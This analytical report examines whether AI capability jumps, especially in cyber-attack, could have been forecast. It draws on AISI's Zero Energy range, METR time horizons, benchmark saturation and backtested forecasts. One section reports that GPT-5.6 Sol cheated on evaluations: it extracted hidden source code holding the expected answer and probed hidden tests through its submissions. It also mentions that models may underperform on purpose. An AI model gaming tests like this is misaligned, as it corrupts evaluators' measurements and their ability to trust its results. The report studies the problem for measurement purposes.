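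The gap is also larger than you would expect from most of Astra's other gains. Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, so its true success rate is at least 76%, at 95% confidence. If its rate were 76% and its odds of success were 3.9 times Sol's, as on CyScenarioBench, Sol would have succeeded about 45% of the time and had only a 5% chance of failing all five attempts. If Astra's odds were instead 11 times Sol's, as on the recent ExploitBench flaws, Sol's success rate would have been about 22%, and five failures would be much less surprising. The Zero Energy result is therefore consistent with the largest gain on the other tests, but only if Astra's perfect record was somewhat lucky.

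#### Could Sol have run out of time?

AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The Astra models' results make this plausible. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the range, at a cost of $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, at $168, making it about 2.8 times as fast. If GPT-6 Astra were faster than Sol by the same factor, Sol would typically have needed about 118 hours, or nearly five days. With a shorter limit, it would have failed most attempts even if it could do everything the task required.

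Zero Energy would then be another case in which a cut-off turned a change in speed into a change from failure to success. The change would still matter, because attackers also have limited time and money, but evaluators could have seen it coming by measuring how far and how fast Sol progressed.

#### Could the range have been easier than intended?

A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. They had no login credentials, but they started much like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. This makes the result weaker evidence that Astra can break in from outside. The error could explain why Astra succeeded where Sol failed only if it helped the Astra models and not Sol. If Sol had the same head start, its failure is a stronger sign of a gap between the models. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

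Other features of the test limit what we can infer about real attacks. The range had automatic defences but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search through but there were also fewer ways in. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. These limits matter much less for comparing Sol with Astra than for judging the danger.

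#### What was missing in Sol?

AISI reported a change in how the models worked as well as in how often they succeeded. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen in its ranges before. If every run depended on this new way of working, that would explain why the score went from zero to 100% with no results in between.

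Irregular's July report suggests that some of this behaviour had appeared earlier. On a single mobile device, Sol had probed one component after another and built its own tools to examine them. It did worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period, and it was clearly limited in attacking hardened targets and coordinating the parts of an operation. Zero Energy requires a model to do all three at once. A reader of the report could have identified the weaknesses that kept Sol from finishing such a range, but could not have predicted that they would mostly disappear within two months.

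There were also signs on easier ranges. GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in some of its attempts in April, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its average success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks as 71.4%, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4. But AISI considers the new range, Zero Energy, significantly harder than The Last Ones and can't put a number on the difference. When two tests are far apart in difficulty, models can pass the easier one and fail the harder one for one generation or several, and evaluators can't predict which.

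AISI tested three models on Zero Energy, all from one developer. Sol, the oldest, scored zero, and the next two got perfect scores. These results are too few to show whether performance jumped or rose steeply but continuously. Older models such as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would probably fail too, so testing models from other companies with abilities between Sol's and Astra's would be more useful.

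### The general indices hardly moved

Astra's general ability gave little reason to expect its cyber results. Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Sol scored 162. (Epoch AI publishes these scores on a scale with larger numbers than the one in Ho and colleagues' paper.) Scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year, and later by about 29. If the two scales are comparable, a four-point gain is seven to 14 weeks of progress. Astra came out eight weeks after Sol's system card, so its gain was ordinary by this measure.

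The gap between Astra and Sol is even smaller on another general index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61.2 on its Intelligence Index and Sol 60.9. Three Claude models in OpenAI's comparison scored higher than both, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

The averages could stay so flat because they combined large gains on some tests with small gains on others. Astra gained less than two points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which Sol already scored 94.6%, and less than one point on LifeSciBench, a biology benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how a model handles unfamiliar environments, the score rose from below 20% to 99.9%, although OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run. Terminal-Bench Science rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. An index that includes many tests with little room for improvement can rise little despite large gains on the others.

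This is an example of an average hiding a jump, and it shows that a smooth general index is of limited use for safety. The ECI may be a good guide to when models will improve, but the step from Sol to Astra crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold even though the ECI rose by only a routine amount. A developer that waits for an unusual rise in general ability before running its dangerous-capability evaluations would have skipped them in August.

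### Which cases count?

Earlier models showed signs before every declared crossing in the table. For Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, this was almost guaranteed because developers declare crossings as a precaution. Google DeepMind's alerts are different because the models reached a warning level below the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also had earlier signs, as estimates of the pace of progress had been rising.

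Earlier models showed signs of GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, both on the same tests and on easier ones. Sol scored well above zero on every public cyber test in the comparison, and both Sol and GPT-5.5 had exploited previously unknown flaws in real systems. However, there was no forecast of the rating. OpenAI rated Sol as High in July and discovered in early August, from a few days of tests, that the next model might be Critical.

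The Zero Energy result came closer to having no earlier signs, but neither AISI nor OpenAI had attached a threshold to that test. OpenAI had declared Astra Critical three months before AISI published the result, and AISI considers the result support for that rating. The previous model never solved the test, and the test's builders expected it to last. The only precursors were successes on easier tasks. Those count as signs under the generous rule, but nobody could have used them to predict when a model would solve the test. Mythos Preview's jump in building exploits was similar in this respect, and it also crossed no threshold, because Anthropic has none for cyber-attack.

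The record is also too short to show that future crossings will follow signs in earlier models. If each crossing had the same independent chance of arriving without signs, five in a row with signs would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 45%. If only Astra counts, because OpenAI declared that crossing on demonstrated ability, the upper limit is 95%.

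## Can the tests still measure the newest models?

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every completed run. The range is therefore saturated for these models, and their success rates don't distinguish them. AISI can still compare the two by time and cost, but most tests yield only a score. On a saturated test, that score stays flat whether the next model is slightly or enormously better, so a jump in capability could go unnoticed.

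### Scores near the ceiling

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) follows this process on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 gained only 3.8 points over GPT-4, but that was more than half of the gain still possible.

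The same improvement raises a score less when the score is already near its maximum. If a model's odds of success triple, a score of 50% rises to 75%, but one of 95% rises only to 98.3%.

When scores on a test plateau, evaluators switch to a harder one, which breaks the series. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4% on it. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. Lee points out that nobody can easily say how much harder this exam is than MMLU. A chart that joined the two would show a plateau, a sharp drop and a steep climb, even if models had improved at the same pace throughout. To join them properly, evaluators have to test the same models on both.

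Models outscored experts on AISI's biology questions long ago, and cyber tests also quickly become too easy. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations meant to last for years that "are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in the claim, but the speed fits AISI's experience with its own cyber ranges.

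### Too few hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but its estimate becomes less precise when a model passes nearly every task. METR estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. With few failures to limit the estimate from above, the upper end of the error band rises.

AISI ran into this problem when Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest cyber tasks on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to show that the model can reliably solve tasks this long. If they were a random sample of cyber tasks that take people eight hours or more, a model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. A model would have to solve 14 out of 14 such tasks to show, with 95% confidence, the 80% success rate that AISI uses for its horizons. The six tasks also don't show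 how much longer a task the model could handle, because the longest takes a person 12 hours and a model that could handle 100-hour tasks would have got the same score.

METR's revised suite, introduced at the end of January 2026, soon had the same problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". The suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate predates METR's correction to its fitting procedure. Going from eight hours to 20 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly six months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

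Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. METR has come to rely more on estimates. It had human timings for six of the 14 tasks that take eight hours or more in its first suite, and for five of 31 in the revised suite. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

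Errors in task lengths probably inflate the newest models' horizons. When evaluators misjudge task lengths at random, the tasks they rate longest tend to be ones they overestimated. A rough correction by METR lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

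### How much the analysis changes the trend

METR's trend changed in January 2026 without any new model, when METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and altered 53. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The old and new figures are both valid, since each is the rate of growth on one collection of tasks, and METR had no strict rule for choosing which tasks to include.

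Switching to a very different kind of task would change the measured horizon far more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, a gap of five to seven doublings within the same generation of models.

METR also replaced its testing software in January. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The measured growth between the two models therefore rose from 5.0 doublings to 5.5, although the models and tasks were identical. METR attributes only a small part of the overall change in its estimates to the software.

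The fitting error that METR corrected in March also made growth look slightly faster than it was, because it tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the largest correction for any recent model, would remove only 0.3 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 and lengthen the doubling time by about 5%.

The table compares the main choices by how far each can change a single recent model's horizon. All figures are for 50% horizons except the token limit figure, which is for AISI's 80% horizon on cyber tasks.

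| Choice | Effect on a leading model's horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing METR's fitting error | Up to 20% lower | 0.3 |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | About 30% lower | 0.5 |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | 0.6 |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | 0.4–0.6 |
| Adding or removing one long task | 14.5 hours becomes 8 or 20 | 0.9 down or 0.5 up |
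| Raising AISI's token limit twentyfold | 2 hours becomes 14 | 2.8 |
| Counting cheating as success | 11.3 hours becomes more than 270 | More than 4.5 |

Each statistical choice shifts the measured horizon by about half a doubling. That hardly matters over the roughly 14 doublings from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, but it can change the conclusion about a single model. When METR left out its published tasks, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrank from about 1.3 doublings to 0.5, while total growth since GPT-4 fell by only a tenth. This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times barely move. The claim that horizons double every few months is therefore much safer than any claim about whether a particular model was a jump.

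### What a token limit hides

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task matters more than any of METR's statistical choices. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, the 80% horizon of frontier models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend became about 60% steeper.

The limit holds back strong models most because long tasks use more tokens. AISI found that the number needed rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A limit of 2.5 million therefore starts to cut off runs at around the hour-long tasks, most of which older models would have failed anyway. Models also face other obstacles, because a limit 20 times as large lengthened the horizon only sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the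 horizon should have lengthened at least twentyfold.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. It is longer than the 12-hour task that AISI had described as its longest, so it probably depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the hardest task. In May, AISI could not calculate the newest models' horizons without the limit. Evaluators have to restrict the newest models to get a long, comparable series, and if they measure those models' full ability instead, they may have nothing to compare it with.

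The token budget used in a test can affect safety decisions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at ten million would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview. Some organisations don't report their token limits, so readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small budget.

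Larger token budgets do not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and METR's results suggest that very large budgets may not help on all software tasks. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden set of tests.

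METR normally marks such attempts as failures. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The 131-day trend line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts about 13 hours for that date. Sol is slightly below the line under METR's usual rule, more than two doublings above it if METR discards the cheating attempts, and more than four doublings above it if METR counts them as successes.

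Counting every case of cheating as a failure probably understates a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting these cases as successes overstates it, because reading the answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so different wording might have given different figures.

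METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model's risk, but the conclusion isn't evidence that progress is gradual, because METR partly assumed gradual progress to reach it.

In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so Sol is not an isolated case. Scores are too high if evaluators miss the cheating, and may be too low if they count it as failure. A model might also underperform on purpose, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this.

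### Missing and mismatched results

METR cautions that its results page is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity, skips some releases, and publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. That last rule is sensible, but it can hide large jumps in capability, because models that far exceed the test suite are the hardest to measure and therefore more likely to be missing from the chart.

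Older models are missing for other reasons. METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models on its revised suite. Developers had withdrawn some of the rest, and others had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the testing software. Leaving out weak models has little effect on a trend in the best scores, but having fewer points makes it harder to notice a departure from that trend.

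AISI's charts of capture-the-flag scores also mix different conditions. On the two easier levels, AISI averaged ten runs for models up to Claude Opus 4 and five for models from GPT-5 onwards, so chance differences between runs affect the newer averages about 40% more. Its chart for the two harder levels starts in August 2025, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks earlier models would have solved with the same 50 million tokens. Readers would need that information to judge whether the later rise was sudden.

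Safeguards also make some scores incomparable. METR received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails, and AISI tested the Astra models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. Scores from such versions don't belong in the same series as scores from models that could refuse. In biology, counting refusals as wrong answers was enough to reverse a trend.

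Developers also control what outsiders may publish. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled how fast the company's models were improving. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

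### Smoother or more abrupt than the truth?

Saturation, tight token limits and counting cheating as failure all lower the strongest models' scores, which makes progress look smoother and slower than it is. Leaving out models too capable for METR to measure has the same effect. Other faults exaggerate change. A shortage of long tasks makes individual steps erratic, and switching to new tasks or software can create a jump in a series where models improved evenly. Overestimated task lengths and METR's old fitting error made recent growth look steeper, but the fitting error changed the doubling time by only about 5%, while AISI's token limit hid a trend that was 60% steeper. A token limit can also create a jump when a model becomes just efficient enough to finish within it, so its effect on a single step is harder to predict than its effect on the trend.

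The evidence that time horizons rose gradually is strong until late 2025. Up to about Claude Opus 4.5, METR had tasks both within and beyond most models' limits, and a leap of three or four doublings would have been obvious under any of its statistical choices. From Opus 4.6 onwards, the evidence is much weaker. Even under METR's usual rule, Sol's interval of five to 40 hours is three doublings wide, so models well above and well below the trend could produce the same result. Kinniment and colleagues regained some range in November with much longer tasks, but their paper's title says capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new suite also has more open-ended tasks, which makes its results harder to link to the old series.

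The lack of a visible jump in time horizons during 2026 is therefore weak evidence that no jump occurred. The harder cyber tests are more informative for that year because older models scored well below the maximum on them, and scores on several of those tests did jump sharply.

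## How well have past trends predicted the next model's scores?

Scores can rise smoothly on a chart even if nobody could have predicted the later ones from the earlier ones. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months for four years, then every four months for a fifth year. A straight line fitted to all five years on a logarithmic chart still explains 99% of the variation, because the fit uses the fifth year's results. But at the end of the fifth year, the actual horizon would be 2.4 times as long as someone extending the trend from the first four years would have predicted.

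A fairer test, called backtesting, fits the trend only to models released before a chosen date and compares its predictions with the later ones. Converting the error into months makes different tests comparable. If the forecast assumes a doubling time of d months, the score arrived early by

d × log₂(actual / predicted)

months. In the example, that is 7 × log₂(2.4), or about nine months.

### Time horizons

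*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software market, fitted a trend to METR's time horizons for frontier models released before late February 2025. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. If horizons on that trend doubled every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, a typical later model reached its horizon about 13 months earlier than predicted.

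The error depends heavily on how many years of data the trend is fitted to. The same study extended two trends from data that ended in April 2026. The trend since 2023 predicted that models would reach tasks that take a working week in December 2026, and the trend since 2019 predicted November 2027. METR's newer tests put GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about a working week, so the first prediction was about three months late and the second about 14. Both errors are approximate because METR had switched to a different set of tasks.

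Predictions also depend on the choice of curve. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted METR's data with a curve that treats reasoning as a separate source of ability that eventually levels off. Its projections matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. In February, both curves were reasonable interpretations of the same smooth data, but the growth METR measured in November favours the exponential.

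Forecasters could in principle predict scores from the causes of progress, such as training compute, instead of from dates, but there is little public data for this. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found only seven systems with both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR.

A forecaster also needs to notice when a trend has changed. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and could detect it with their general-ability index within two to three months under moderate noise. But when they simulated steady progress, the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so forecasters who revised their forecasts after every detection would often be responding to noise.

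### Agent scores at the end of 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made one of the few published forecasts of agent scores that anyone can now check. They backtested six methods on 38 models, mostly using question-answering tests. For the forecast, they first fitted a straight line between release date and a model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers. They then fitted an S-curve between that rating and the benchmark score.

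In the backtests, this method's typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtests gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the same benchmarks at around the same time. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs to fix, and Cybench is a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

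| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The survey and the extrapolation did about equally well on the first two benchmarks, and the survey did much better on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair to the extrapolation, because Pimpale and colleagues had only RE-Bench scores from agents with little elicitation, while the table shows their forecasts for well-elicited agents on the other two benchmarks. They had also warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

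The RE-Bench forecast put expert-level scores around December 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by the end of 2025, about a year early. The forecast's interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was wide enough to include almost any other. The Cybench forecast was 66% in January 2026 and 90% that December. An S-curve through those two points reaches 82% around July 2026, at least six months after models did. By the same calculation, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was up to four months too early.

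Both methods underestimated scores on Cybench, which measures the most obviously dangerous of these skills. According to Epoch AI, some survey respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. Respondents could also give 80% confidence ranges. About 87% of those ranges contained the actual result for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 70% did for Cybench.

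The survey's median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first applied the rating as a precaution, so the forecasters may have misjudged the company's caution more than the models' ability.

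### Biology experts' forecasts

The largest forecasting error on a dangerous-capability test came from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, published in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Their median forecast was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The forecast was therefore at least 56 months too late.

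An error that large comes partly from misjudging what existing models could do. Models were already close to the threshold when the experts answered, and a forecast that starts from the wrong level will be wrong even if its growth rate is right. SecureBio and its partners announced the test only in 2025, so the experts probably had no series of past scores to extrapolate from.

The mistake also affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most had not expected AI to do so until the next decade.

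Experts underestimated models' scores on a written test, but forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the novice laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events. Most of them expected language models to be more useful than they were. The median forecaster also expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did.

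### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI progress for years, came third in the AI Digest survey despite predicting scores that were too high on most benchmarks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours.

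Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 12 takes 1.3 doublings, more than half of the 2.3 doublings forecast for the whole year. Cotra then calculated what different doubling times would have implied for the end of 2026, starting from five hours in January.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
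| Since 2024 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the estimate to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real. The calculation also counted growth only from January, although Opus 4.5 had come out in November, so it left out a month of growth. Cotra later thought that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years.

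If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September, models probably passed the forecast 24 hours around June, half a year early. The 43-hour projection looks much more accurate, though it may still prove too low by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the December estimate to more than 100 hours. METR has not published a reliable measurement of a horizon that long.

Cotra's forecast for general ability has held up better. It assumed that the Epoch Capabilities Index would keep growing at its recent rate of about 15.5 points a year, from 154 to 169 at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September is close to that path. So a forecaster could be nearly right about general ability and still be months late on the length of tasks models can finish.

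### Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

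Some of the errors were large. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several concern mathematics or company revenue, so the review is better evidence about AI forecasting in general than about dangerous capabilities.

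Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated gains on low scores as small, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI research becoming automated during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

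### Extrapolation or judgement?

The table converts the main forecasts into months. The actual dates for the two long time horizons are estimates based on GPT-6 Astra.

| Forecast | Method | Expected | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-week horizon (*The Customer Is the Builder*) | Trend since 2023 | Dec 2026 | Sep 2026 | 3 months too slow |
| Working-week horizon (same study) | Trend since 2019 | Nov 2027 | Sep 2026 | 14 months too slow |
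| 82% on Cybench (Pimpale and colleagues) | Trend in ratings | About Jul 2026 | By Dec 2025 | At least 6 months too slow |
| Expert level on RE-Bench (same study) | Trend in ratings | Dec 2026 | By Dec 2025 | About 12 months too slow |
| 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified (same study) | Trend in ratings | About Sep 2025 | By Dec 2025 | Up to 4 months too fast |
| 24-hour horizon (Cotra) | Judgement, starting from a trend | Dec 2026 | About Jun 2026 | 6 months too slow |
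| Three-hour horizon at 80% success (Todd) | Judgement of most forecasters | Dec 2026 | Apr 2026 | 8 months too slow |
| Top virology team's score (Williams and colleagues) | Expert judgement | After 2030 | Apr 2025 | At least 56 months too slow |

Extending a recent trend was more accurate than expert judgement that ignored trends, in some cases by years. Extending an old trend was no more accurate than informed judgement, and the AI Digest respondents predicted RE-Bench scores better than a formal model did. Assuming that growth would continue at the rate of the last year or two was one of the simplest ways to forecast time horizons and also the most accurate.

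Seven of the eight forecasts underestimated growth, but most of them missed the same event, the acceleration that began in 2024. They are closer to one large error than to seven separate ones, which makes them weaker evidence of a lasting bias. If growth slows, forecasters who have learned to rely on the recent trend will overestimate future scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

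In cyber-attack, even the recent trend predicted slower progress than occurred. Claude Mythos Preview far exceeded both of AISI's fitted trends, one of which AISI had updated only two months earlier, and Zero Energy's builders did not expect a model to solve it so soon. A forecaster who avoided every mistake that Cotra and Todd describe still would not have predicted either result.

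## Does a gradual rise leave enough time to act?

A forecast of a dangerous capability is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of that time. Suppose a developer starts to worry when a model can do two-hour tasks, and wants safeguards ready before any model can do 16-hour tasks. These figures are only an example, since no developer uses a 16-hour horizon as its threshold. The horizon would have to double three times to go from two hours to 16. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take 10.8 months, with a range of 6.3 to 14.7 months across METR's interval for the doubling time.

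The recent rise also left little time to prepare. On METR's revised suite, o3 had a time horizon of two hours in April 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours a little under 12 months later. About half of that growth, measured in doublings, came after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours. A developer that began preparing then had only 4.4 months before Mythos Preview.

### What is left after the delays

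Measurement takes up some of this time. According to Constantin, AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and took four days. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on 1 December, three weeks after testing began. Other results can take longer, and METR warns that its measurements may come some time after a model's release.

Internal use further shortens the time to act, because a developer's staff use a model before the public does. OpenAI announced 27 days before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. Evaluators also need a new test if the existing ones are too easy, and AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range.

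The table subtracts these delays from the time the three doublings take. It also shows the effect of a single release two doublings ahead of the trend, which removes 7.2 months at METR's central estimate.

| Months left to build safeguards | Doubling in 2.1 months | In 3.6 months | In 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doublings, no delays | 6.3 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| After three weeks of measurement and 27 days of internal use | 4.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
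| Same delays, plus five months for a new test | −0.3 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Same delays, no new test, one release two doublings early | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| All of these together | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.7 |

A negative number means work on safeguards would start after a model had crossed the threshold. The five months matter only if the developer waits for the new test before starting the safeguards, and it could do both at once.

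Whether nine months is enough depends on the safeguard. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra in about four weeks, but it was adding to existing ones. For a safeguard that takes L months to build, with delays of D months and a doubling time of d, the first sign has to appear when the horizon is below the threshold by a factor of at least

2^((L + D)/d)

If the safeguard takes a year and the delays take 1.6 months, the factor is about 14, so the developer would have to start when models could do tasks of about 70 minutes. At the old doubling time of seven months, the developer could have waited until models could do tasks of about four hours. If the developer also allows for one release two doublings ahead of the trend, the factor is four times larger, and it would have to start when models could do tasks of about 17 minutes.

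### How easily tests can miss a crossing

The calculation so far assumes that evaluators notice every sign as soon as a model shows it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models imperfect tests. It puts all dangers on a single scale, y, and gives the tests at each level a sensitivity, r(y), the rate at which they detect a model that has reached that level. It assumes that tests never give false alarms, so the evaluators' estimate, which is the highest level any test has detected, can be too low but never too high.

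If the threshold is at y\* and the model has really reached y_t, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y\* to y_t

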